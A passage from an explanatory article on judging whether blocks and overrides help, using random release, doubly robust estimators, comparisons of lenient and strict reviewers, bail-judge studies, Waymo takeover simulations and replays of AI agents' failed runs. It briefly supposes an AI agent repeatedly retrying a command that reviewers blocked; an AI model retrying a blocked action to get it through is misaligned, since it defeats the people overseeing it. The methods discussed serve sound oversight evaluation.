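| 62 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

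In this example, raising the cut-off from 50 to 62 would let a legitimate kind of payment through without missing any more fraud. Four payments are far too few to act on, but the same calculation works with millions. One set of released payments can test any number of rules, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the rules the company runs on customers.

How useful the data are depends on which cases the company releases. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a service that chooses what to recommend from 10,000 items, in order to evaluate a policy that recommends only the 10 best. A thousand observations from a policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random.

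The wholesaler would save much less, since it has only two choices for each order. But if it is considering easier credit for new customers, it should concentrate its releases on them. Douglas and colleagues show that uniform randomisation gives the best protection against a large error when an organisation knows nothing about which policy it will want to test or how the actions will turn out.

### Combining releases with predictions

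Weighting alone can give a poor estimate after an unlucky draw. Suppose 50 of the 100 blocked orders are from new customers and 50 are from established ones, but 14 of the 20 released orders are from new customers. If 12 released orders go unpaid, weighting gives an estimate of 60 unpaid orders, even though the sample contains too many new customers, who are riskier.

A doubly robust estimator can adjust for this by using a prediction for every order. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe it as a baseline prediction with a correction wherever a result is available:

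- estimated bad orders = sum of predictions for all orders + sum of (*y* − prediction) / *p* over orders that shipped

Suppose a model gives new customers an 80 per cent chance of not paying and established customers a 20 per cent chance. It then predicts 40 + 10 = 50 unpaid orders among the 100 blocked. For the 20 released orders, it predicts 11.2 + 1.2 = 12.4 unpaid, but only 12 go unpaid. Each released order represents five blocked ones, so the difference of −0.4 is multiplied by five, and the corrected estimate is 50 − 2 = 48.

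The name refers to the estimate's two chances to be right, since it is unbiased if either the predictions or the release probabilities are accurate. Under random release, the organisation knows the probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad. If the model had predicted that every blocked customer would pay, the baseline would be 0 and the correction would be 12 × 5 = 60, which gives the same estimate as weighting alone. A good model reduces the margin of error. The analyst should build the model from other data, such as an earlier month's releases, so that its predictions aren't compared with the same results used to build it.

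### When the release probability is zero

Weighting cannot make up for cases that the organisation never releases. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) includes a proof that collecting more data under the same policy does not help. The analyst needs either an assumption that connects these cases to the released ones, or a policy that gives them some chance of being released.

Suppose 10 of the wholesaler's 100 blocked orders are for more than £50,000, and it never releases orders of that size. It releases 18 of the other 90 at random, and 9 go unpaid, which suggests that 45 of the 90 would. Adding the 45 unpaid orders that staff allowed gives a total of 90, or up to 100 if the large orders would also go unpaid. Leaving sampling error aside, the unassisted failure rate is between 9 and 10 per cent. The range is much wider in money, because the 10 large orders could cost more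 than £500,000.

An analyst could leave out the large orders, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population under study. The estimate would cover only orders of up to £50,000, and the manager may be most worried about larger ones.

The wholesaler can still compare two rules that treat the large orders alike, because the unknown results of those orders cancel out. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows this for choices between software tools.

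### Releases in lending, fraud and content moderation

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* reports that 66 per cent of these loans went bad, compared with 39 per cent of those Monedo approved in the usual way. The random approvals therefore produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

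The random loans represent all applicants, not only those whom Monedo refused. According to the paper, the company historically accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants. If the random and ordinary loans are comparable, about 73 to 84 per cent of refused applicants would have had bad loans, so most refusals were right, but roughly a sixth to a quarter turned away people who would have repaid.

The researchers also used the random loans to test methods that rely only on ordinary lending records. They adapted a doubly robust estimator to predict the share of bad loans among those a scoring model would accept. Its typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with less than 4 when they ignored the refused applicants. The estimator needs either its estimated chances of acceptance or its predictions of loan outcomes to be right, and without random approvals both can be wrong.

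Recent research suggests that making some decisions at random can reduce performance only slightly. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomising 8 per cent of decisions lowered the average score per decision by about 0.5 per cent. The simulation didn't measure the full effect on the money collected, and a real collector might lose more from a bad decision.

Some organisations randomise by user. The food delivery company Deliveroo tested rules that send certain payments for an extra identity check. Its *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes exempting one group of users from a rule, keeping the rest subject to it, and monitoring both groups.

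Content platforms can do the same with posts they would otherwise make less visible. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the social platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited, what they read or what they posted. Comparing users makes sense because any effect of offensive posts might build up over weeks, and releasing one post at random would not reveal it.

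In fraud detection, an investigator can sometimes establish the truth without letting the payment through, because whether a card is stolen doesn't depend on what happens to the payment. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes auditing cases chosen at random with a known probability. This takes analysts' time instead of causing fraud losses. Such audits wouldn't work for the wholesaler, because no investigator can establish whether a shop would have paid an invoice it never received.

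Deng's method also allows for outdated evidence by adding a safety margin that grows with the average age of the audits. Fraud labels arrive late, and past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's payments without some limit on how fast fraud changes. With simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming the risk did not change, the evidence justified automating between 67 and 84 per cent of cases. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually took more of the analysts' time than automation saved.

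The alternative is to guess the missing results. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a fraud-blocking system on payments that an older system had blocked, using risk scores from newer models in place of known results. Over a four-month test, its precision, weighted by payment value, averaged 6.83 percentage points higher than the production model's. The paper warns against treating the guesses as true results, because they can carry over the old system's bias if that system relied on information the newer models lack. Releasing a small random sample of blocked payments would be one way to check the guesses.

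### Harm to people who did not agree to it

Random release means deliberately doing something that a reviewer judged harmful. If an engineer blocks a pressure setting that could burst a gas main, nobody should try it one time in fifty to see whether the engineer was right. The same goes for a command that might delete a live database with no backup. Release is easiest to defend when the loss is limited and falls on the organisation that learns from it.

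Often someone other than the company bears part of the harm. A cardholder may find a fraudulent charge on a statement, and a shop owner may take on a debt that the business can't repay. A lender can ask applicants in advance for their consent to random approvals, though an applicant desperate for money may agree to a loan they can't afford. A payment company can't ask the owner of a stolen card for consent, because it doesn't know that someone else is making the payment.

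Never releasing any blocked actions also harms people without their consent. If the wholesaler makes 40 false blocks a month, it turns away 480 good orders a year, and the shops that placed them can't prove they would have paid. This is a strong argument for releasing small orders, but it does not support releasing actions that could injure someone, because the people at risk are not the ones who would gain from fewer false blocks.

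Liability is a further problem. If a release goes wrong, the decision record will show that a reviewer identified the danger and the organisation went ahead anyway, which could be damaging evidence in court. Contracts may not settle who pays. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says businesses are ultimately responsible for the payments they choose to accept, including those that turn out to be fraudulent. If a payment company let a suspicious payment through for its own research, the seller could object that it never chose to accept it. The company and the seller would need to agree beforehand who covers such losses.

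The size of the loss also varies between sellers. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast, Emily Sands of Stripe explains that a seller of physical goods loses the product and the shipping cost, while a software company usually loses much less. Releasing only blocked payments to software companies would cost less, but fraud against them may differ from fraud against sellers of physical goods.

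### Rare disasters

Random release works poorly for harms that are rare and severe. Suppose reviewers block 100,000 commands from an AI agent, and 10 of them would have destroyed important data. If the organisation releases 1 per cent of the blocked commands at random, it carries out 1,000 commands and has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the 10 destructive ones.

If none of the 1,000 releases destroys data, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 blocked commands were destructive. That limit is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. If one release destroys data, it counts as 100 destructive commands and makes the estimate ten times too high. A reliable estimate would require tens of thousands of releases, including several that destroyed data.

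### Reviewers and fraudsters who adapt

A clerk who knows that a computer may reverse a block might take less care over it, or block more orders, assuming the good ones may still ship. A clerk who is certain that an order is fraudulent might phone the warehouse to stop it from shipping. If nobody interferes with the releases, the weighted estimate would still describe the clerk's decisions under the new arrangement, but those decisions may differ from earlier ones.

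Keeping the scheme secret from staff would be hard to justify, and the secret probably wouldn't last. The wholesaler could instead tell the clerks that it releases a few blocked orders at random, select each one only after the clerk has decided, and not reveal which orders it selected until the results are in. It could also run the scheme in randomly chosen weeks and compare how often clerks block orders in weeks with and without it. Clerks would have to know which weeks included the scheme for the comparison to show how they react to it.

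People trying to get past a check can exploit the randomness by retrying. If a payment company gives each blocked attempt a 5 per cent chance of going through, someone who tries a stolen card ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also violate the statistical method's assumption that cases are independent. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw for the whole payment session, then either allow or block every attempt in it. If an AI agent keeps retrying a blocked command, its attempts also need to share one draw.

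### Releasing less, or something smaller

An organisation can restrict releases to actions it can undo. For a coding agent, these might include edits to files with saved earlier versions, but not emails or payments. The results will apply only to reversible actions, so the catch rate for the most dangerous actions will remain unknown.

The wholesaler can also cap its losses. If no released order can lose more than £1,000, releasing 20 orders risks at most £20,000. The wholesaler should fix the number of releases in advance rather than stop when losses reach a limit, because a run of bad orders would end the test when the share of bad orders in the sample was unusually high, and the estimate would tend to exaggerate the danger.

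Another option is to release only borderline cases. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies a lender that sometimes approves applicants below its usual credit-score cut-off, but never those below a second, lower limit. The lender adjusts both this limit and the frequency of the extra approvals as it learns. The paper proves that this can correct a biased picture of the applicants if their scores follow a distribution with a single peak. Below the lower limit, the lender has to rely on that assumption because it has no results to check it against.

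Yang and colleagues also suggest a smaller version of the blocked action, such as a very small loan or a credit card with a low limit. The wholesaler could ship 4 patio heaters for £840 instead of the 40 the shop ordered for £8,400. This limits the loss, but the result is less informative, because a shop might pay £840 to keep its account open and still default on £8,400. In their model, approving the full amount corrects the data faster than offering a smaller amount, but under certain conditions it also costs more.

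## Can differences between reviewers reveal whether overrides help?

A strict reviewer blocks some actions that a more lenient colleague would have allowed. If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, comparing the two reviewers' results can show what the strict reviewer's extra blocks achieved, without anyone having to release a blocked action on purpose. Economists have used this natural experiment mainly to study bail judges.

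### A lenient clerk and a strict one

Suppose two clerks review the wholesaler's 1,000 orders, and the order system assigns each order at random:

| | Lenient clerk | Strict clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Blocked | 25 | 75 |
| Shipped and paid | 445 | 410 |
| Shipped and unpaid | 30 | 15 |

Random assignment gives both clerks about the same number of bad orders. The strict clerk shipped 15 fewer of them, so must have blocked 15 more. By the same reasoning, the strict clerk must have blocked 35 more good orders. With a £1,000 loss on each unpaid order and a £200 profit on each paid one, the 50 extra blocks saved £15,000 and gave up £7,000 in profit.

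The comparison also narrows the range for the catch rate. Each clerk received at least 30 bad orders, because the lenient clerk shipped that many. Each received at most 55, the total if all 25 of the lenient clerk's blocks were right. The 1,000 orders therefore included between 60 and 110 bad ones. The clerks shipped 45 of these, so their joint catch rate was between 25 and 59 per cent. Without the comparison, the range was 0 to 69 per cent.

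These figures don't account for sampling error, which is large for a single month. Chance could move the difference of 15 unpaid orders by about 13 either way. After a year of similar months, the difference would be 180, with a margin of about 45. The strict clerk's 600 extra blocks would break even if they included 100 bad orders, and even the low end of that range, about 135, is above 100.

To get a single catch rate, an analyst has to estimate what share of orders would go unpaid if a clerk blocked none. The strict clerk ships 85 per cent of orders, and 3.5 per cent of those go unpaid. The lenient clerk ships 95 per cent, and 6.3 per cent of those go unpaid. A straight line through these two points reaches 7.7 per cent when a clerk ships everything. That implies 77 bad orders in 1,000 and a catch rate of 42 per cent.

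The relationship may not be a straight line, because a lenient clerk probably blocks only the most alarming orders. If 60 of the 100 blocked orders were bad, as in the example of random release, then 22 or 23 of the lenient clerk's 25 blocks were right. The failure rate with no blocks would then be 10.5 per cent, well above the straight-line estimate. A third clerk who blocked almost nothing would make that rate much easier to estimate.

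### Assumptions behind the comparison

Orders have to be assigned to the clerks at random, or close to it. If a manager sends doubtful orders to the strict clerk, that clerk's results will look worse than they should. If the strict clerk had received ten more bad orders than the lenient clerk, the strict clerk would have blocked 25 more bad orders, but the difference in unpaid orders would still be 15. An analyst can check whether the two clerks received orders of similar size from customers with similar credit scores, but that check won't reveal whether a manager sends the strict clerk orders that "look odd".

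For the comparison to work, the clerks must also affect payment only by allowing or blocking orders. If the strict clerk phones customers to remind them about invoices, more of them may pay, and the effect of the calls will look like an effect of the blocks.

Many studies also assume that the strict reviewer blocks everything the lenient one would block, and more. Economists call this monotonicity. The differences of 15 bad orders and 35 good ones don't depend on this assumption, but we need it to conclude that 30 per cent (15 out of 50) of the orders that only the strict clerk would block are bad. Suppose the strict clerk ships 10 bad orders that the lenient clerk would have blocked. Then the orders that only the strict clerk would block number 60, of which 25 are bad, so their failure rate is 42 per cent.

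Consistent ordering usually fails when reviewers differ in skill. If the strict clerk is also better at spotting bad customers, the comparison mixes the effect of blocking more with the effect of choosing better. Telling the lenient clerk to block 50 more orders might then prevent far fewer than 15 defaults.

### Testing an algorithm on a lenient reviewer's cases

Contraction, a method used in the 2017 paper that named the selective-labels problem, relies on differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with people. At the wholesaler, an analyst would start with the 475 orders that the lenient clerk shipped, all of which have known results. The analyst would rank them by the assistant's risk score and remove the 50 riskiest, leaving 425, the same number that the strict clerk shipped. If 20 of the 50 had gone unpaid, 10 unpaid orders would remain, compared with the strict clerk's 15.

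In this example, the 50 blocks based on the score were better chosen than the strict clerk's equivalent blocks. But the lenient clerk had already blocked 25 orders, so the result reflects that clerk's decisions and the score combined. It would reflect the score alone only if using the score would also have blocked those 25.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions to jail or release defendants. It used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and gave the algorithm each defendant's current case, criminal record and age. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, according to the results quoted in Chilton's *Judges as Referees*.

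Those figures come from simulating the algorithm's choices among all defendants, including those the judges had jailed, so they also depend on estimates of how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The study is evidence that the judges ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm did. But the judges never saw this algorithm's advice, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a judge overrides a recommendation.

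### Judges who overrode a recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges. Judges detained 12 per cent of defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Only the first kind of override blocks a recommendation in the wholesaler's sense, but the main results combine both kinds.

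A judge may override an algorithm because they tolerate a different level of risk or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Since the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct comes from whom the judge chose.

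This requires results for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The researchers took all defendants at or below a given score, plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for other scores. Cases reached judges almost at random within a shift, so the end of each line estimates the misconduct rate for everyone at or below that score.

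Without the variation between judges, worst-case bounds would have been almost useless. Anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of the judges could have been less accurate than the algorithm. With it, the working paper's estimates were:

| Comparison at the same release rate | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct among released defendants, on average | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
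| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |

The last figure is much less certain than the others, and the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The 2025 version also reports that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better.

The working paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 147 would have done so if judges had released everyone. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have added only 15 cases, a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among the people released. Sampling error would allow a rate of up to about 20 per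 cent for the detained group, which is still only slightly above the rate for those released.

The method allows judges to differ in skill and in how they rank defendants, and the data suggest that they do. The defendants' misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge near the top of the range than for one near the bottom. More lenient judges didn't have higher misconduct rates among the people they released, as they should have if all the judges had ranked defendants identically.

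The estimates depend on extending the lines correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines don't have to extend far. The researchers also extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed that all the remaining defendants would have committed misconduct, which is the assumption least favourable to the algorithm. Even then, 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

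The comparison also treats preventing misconduct as the judges' only goal. The law in this city requires that, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, counted only new arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The wholesaler would find this assumption harder to defend, because a clerk might knowingly ship a risky order to keep an important customer. If the customer defaulted, a comparison based on payment alone would count that decision as a mistake.

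### Randomising who sees the advice

All of the judges in that study saw the algorithm's recommendation, which may have changed their decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Comparing reviewers who all see the same advice can't show how they would have decided without it.

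In the Dane County trial, chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. To see what this makes it possible to learn, suppose the wholesaler hides the assistant's recommendation from its clerks for 1,000 randomly chosen orders and shows it for another 1,000:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped and paid | 855 | 880 |
| Shipped and unpaid | 45 | 40 |
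| Blocked | 100 | 80 |

Every good order is either shipped or falsely blocked, and both groups contain about the same number of good orders. If clerks who see the recommendation ship 25 more good orders, they must make 25 fewer false blocks. They also ship 5 fewer bad orders, so they make 30 fewer errors in total. The analyst can calculate this without knowing how many false blocks either group made.

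Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this result in general form, with a weight for how bad each kind of error is. One step has a reversed sign in their 2025 article but is correct in their 2024 preprint. Unlike estimates from an ordinary log, the proof doesn't assume that the log includes everything the judge knew. It assumes that a recommendation affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if the judge told the person about the recommendation. The proof also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change decisions in others. To make that more plausible, the researchers used only the 1,891 first arrests.

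Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they couldn't see it and in 24 per cent when they could, so the advice had some influence. But it made no significant difference to how often judges were wrong. They set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. The researchers also found no clear evidence that seeing the advice made judges better at deciding when to depart from it. These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

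A trial like this measures the effect of showing advice, not the quality of the advice. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe an earlier trial in which caseworkers could see which employment programme a tool recommended for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so even good advice would have looked useless.

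Comparing judges who saw the advice with the tool acting alone is a better way to find out whether overrides help, because the two differ only where a judge overrode the tool. The 2024 preprint reports that, for missed hearings and new violent crime, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors if unnecessary bail and unwise release count equally, so overrides helped on balance in those results.

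The answer can depend on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. When the outcome was any new crime, the researchers could conclude that judges working without the tool did better only if they counted unnecessary bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

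This seems to contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where overrides made decisions worse. One likely reason is that the two tools differed in strictness. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 35 per cent of cases, but judges who saw its advice set bail in 26 per cent. Many overrides there may have corrected a tool that was too strict, even if it ranked people well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended detention in 16 per cent of cases and judges detained 17 per cent, and comparing them at the same release rate removed the remaining difference in strictness. Judges there could still have improved on the algorithm by better choosing whom to release, but most did not.

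### When the displayed score is wrong

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied overrides at a child-welfare hotline, where a tool gave call workers a risk score to help them decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A software fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers could identify these errors without knowing what later happened to the child, so they could check whether workers overrode the wrong scores more often.

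Once workers had the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk. This suggests that they were using other information about the case rather than simply deferring to the score.

The study shows that overrides were concentrated where the score was wrong, but it doesn't show that they made children safer. A miscalculated score may also be easier to notice than one that is correctly calculated but misleading. A clerk who knew the customer might spot at once that the wholesaler's assistant had loaded the wrong shop's payment history, but might not notice when a customer's good payment history hid a failing business.

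### Average reviewers and good ones

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) challenges the assumption that a human reviewer protects people from a bad algorithm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight, and argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. In his view, the policies also shift the blame for harm to the junior staff who operate the algorithms, and give governments a reason to adopt flawed ones.

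The average result from the mid-Atlantic city supports the first part of Green's argument. The Dane County trial and the child-welfare study count against any general claim that overrides do harm. Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. A policy that only requires a person to make the final decision would treat the Dane County judges and the mid-Atlantic judges alike.

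An average can also hide reviewers whose overrides help. In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides increased misconduct on average, but about one judge in ten made better choices than the algorithm. Preventing all overrides would have lost those judges' improvements along with the other judges' mistakes.

Luck explained only part of these differences. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier half predicted that a judge's misconduct rate would be 1 percentage point higher than the algorithm's, the rate in the later half was about 0.7 points higher on average. But the estimate for any single judge was usually too imprecise to act on, so the researchers mostly compared groups. An organisation with a few hundred cases per reviewer would have the same problem deciding whom to trust with overrides.

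Override rates wouldn't help identify the good reviewers. More and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender and political affiliation didn't predict skill either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. If these patterns caused the difference, training might improve decisions more than banning overrides would.

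Greater public scrutiny doesn't seem to be enough to reduce misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Because a reviewer's strictness can vary over time, an analyst should compare reviewers who worked during the same period.

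Reviewers may also perform poorly because they rarely learn how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to earlier research in which people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. It examines whether the study designs are partly responsible, since people need to see the correct answer after each case to learn when to rely on advice. A clerk who blocks orders gets feedback only on the ones that ship. The clerk learns from unpaid invoices to be stricter but never finds out which blocked customers would have paid. Reviewers could therefore gain years of experience without getting better at judging which orders to block.

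### When there is nobody to compare

An organisation with only one reviewer can't use these comparisons. Comparing that reviewer's strict months with their lenient ones is a poor substitute, because the customers may also differ. An automated check that applies the same limit to every case also counts as one reviewer, however many copies are running. The organisation could randomly assign cases to a stricter or more lenient version, but that would be a form of deliberate release, with the same risks.

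Coding agents present a further problem because the user who approves an agent's commands usually also chose the task. A cautious engineer may work on live databases while a relaxed one builds prototypes, so comparing the damage their agents cause reveals little about their judgement. Specialist teams have the same problem whenever the hardest cases go to the most experienced person. Randomly assigning cases within a team can solve it, provided every member is qualified to review every case.

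The log also has to record who reviewed each case, including the cases that went ahead, and how the case reached that person. If it records the clerk only when an order is blocked, an analyst can't work out how many of each clerk's shipped orders went unpaid.

Even with good records and random assignment, comparing reviewers can't show what would have happened if actions that every reviewer blocks had gone ahead. If no clerk ever ships an order above £50,000, for example, there are no results for orders that large. The most dangerous recommendations are probably in this group, since even a lenient engineer would refuse a pressure setting that would obviously burst a gas main.

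## Can simulation or replay show what a blocked action would have done?

When an action is too dangerous for any reviewer to allow or any organisation to release at random, an analyst can still replay the decision on a copy of the situation and carry out the action there. The analyst can't copy people, such as another driver or a customer, so a model has to simulate their behaviour. The replay is then a counterfactual simulation, and its result depends partly on the model's predictions of what those people would have done.

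### How Waymo simulated its operators' takeovers

In 2019, self-driving cars from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over from the software at any time. Each takeover, or disengagement, stopped whatever the software was about to do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimated what would have happened without the takeovers. It included every disengagement, whereas California's reporting rules covered only certain kinds.

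The researchers first gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and let it drive a simulated car from there. They used the version that had been running in the car that day, because Waymo had since improved the software using these same takeovers, and a newer version could have given misleading results. Everyone else on the road moved exactly as in the recording. If the simulated car never overlapped with anyone, they counted no contact.

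An overlap in the simulation did not prove that a crash would have happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation, the software slows the car much more, and the car behind drives into it. But the driver behind kept going in the recording only because the Waymo car did too. If the Waymo car had slowed, that driver would probably have braked.

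For cases with an overlap, the researchers therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model simulates a driver who notices something unexpected, reacts after a delay, and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

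The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, and everything before the takeover had really happened. In that time, a driver can do little except brake or swerve, earlier or later. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) contrasts this approach with simulating whole journeys from old logs, which covers far more driving but is less credible.

The models were also deterministic, so they always gave the same response to the same situation. Real drivers vary, and one who is looking away will brake late. A case that would have ended in contact three times out of ten counted as either a contact or no contact. Schwall and colleagues chose this approach for simplicity and transparency, and suggest assigning probabilities as an improvement.

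The method used the human models only after an overlap, so they could remove a contact but could not add one where the recorded paths did not overlap. If the software's next move would have startled a cyclist into swerving towards the car, the method could have missed any resulting contact.

In one case, the result depended heavily on an assumption about another driver. Late at night, a car driving on the wrong side of the road came towards the Waymo vehicle. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not have swerved. If that driver had reacted, there might have been no collision.

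### Did the operators prevent 62 per cent of crashes?

The study added 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020. Across all this driving, it found 47 contacts:

| Type of contact | Number | How the study listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Happened on the road | 18 | Actual |
| Happened after a takeover, but was worse in simulation | 2 | Simulated |
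| Happened only in simulation | 27 | Simulated |
| Total | 47 | 18 actual, 29 simulated |

If the simulations were right, operators prevented 27 of the 46 contacts they could have affected, or 59 per cent. A later claim that they prevented 62 per cent of crashes comes from dividing 29 by 47. The 29 include two contacts that did happen and that operators only made less severe, and the 47 include one that happened with no operator in the car.

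This catch rate covers contacts of any kind, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In 14 of the 18 listed as actual, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator could have done little to prevent. Waymo also selected and trained its operators, so the figure is weak evidence of how well an ordinary driver would supervise a car.

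In simulation, 29 disengagements led to contact and more than 99.9 per cent did not, so operators must have taken over more than 29,000 times. Those without simulated contact cannot all be counted as false blocks, because only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety. A takeover can also prevent a near miss or a traffic violation that would not have ended in contact.

With so many disengagements, even a very accurate simulator could produce a misleading total. If it wrongly reported contact in 1 in 1,000 harmless disengagements, it would add about 29 false contacts, as many as the study found. Missed contacts would bias the catch rate in the other direction. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and some events without simulated contact might have ended in a collision.

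### What changed when the operators left

When software runs without an operator, nobody blocks its actions, so every action has a result. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It also called for improvements to federal monitoring of automated vehicles.

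These comparisons still depend on how often people would have crashed on the same journeys, which nobody observed. Waymo estimates this from police records, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. The adjustments are uncertain, but they rest on records of many real crashes, whereas the 2019 simulations had to predict how one driver would react in a particular second.

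The driverless record doesn't show whether the 27 collisions that occurred only in simulation would really have happened. The software has changed since 2019, and Waymo now operates in more cities. Most organisations can't get this kind of evidence, because removing the reviewer to learn what harm they prevent would expose people to all of it at once.

### Replaying an agent's mistakes

An AI agent's actions in a computer system are easier to replay than a car's, because a computer can restore an earlier state exactly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this ability to test whether one AI model could rescue another from a mistake. They built a simulated online shop in which AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted stock and emailed customers. A program then checked whether the final records were exactly right.

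Each test has four steps:

1. The software repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen point, and checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte.
2. It carries out a replacement action in place of the agent's original one.
3. The same agent continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps. The researchers run this continuation five times, because the agent doesn't always behave the same way.
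4. They repeat the procedure with the agent's original action. They call this the placebo.

The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

- causal repair = (successes after the replacement / 5) − (successes after the original action / 5)

The placebo matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. The researchers restarted failed runs at random steps using the agent's own actions, and 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a supervisor would have received credit for those recoveries. With the placebo result subtracted, the average effect of a random restart was −0.6 percentage points, close to the expected zero.

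The placebo can also help identify a harmful intervention. In one failed run, a model proposed changing the amount of a refund. None of the five continuations with the new amount succeeded, but three of the five with the original amount did, so the score was −60 points.

When evaluating a block, the placebo supplies the missing result, because it shows what follows if the original action goes ahead. The formula becomes:

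- effect of a block = success rate after the block − success rate after the blocked action

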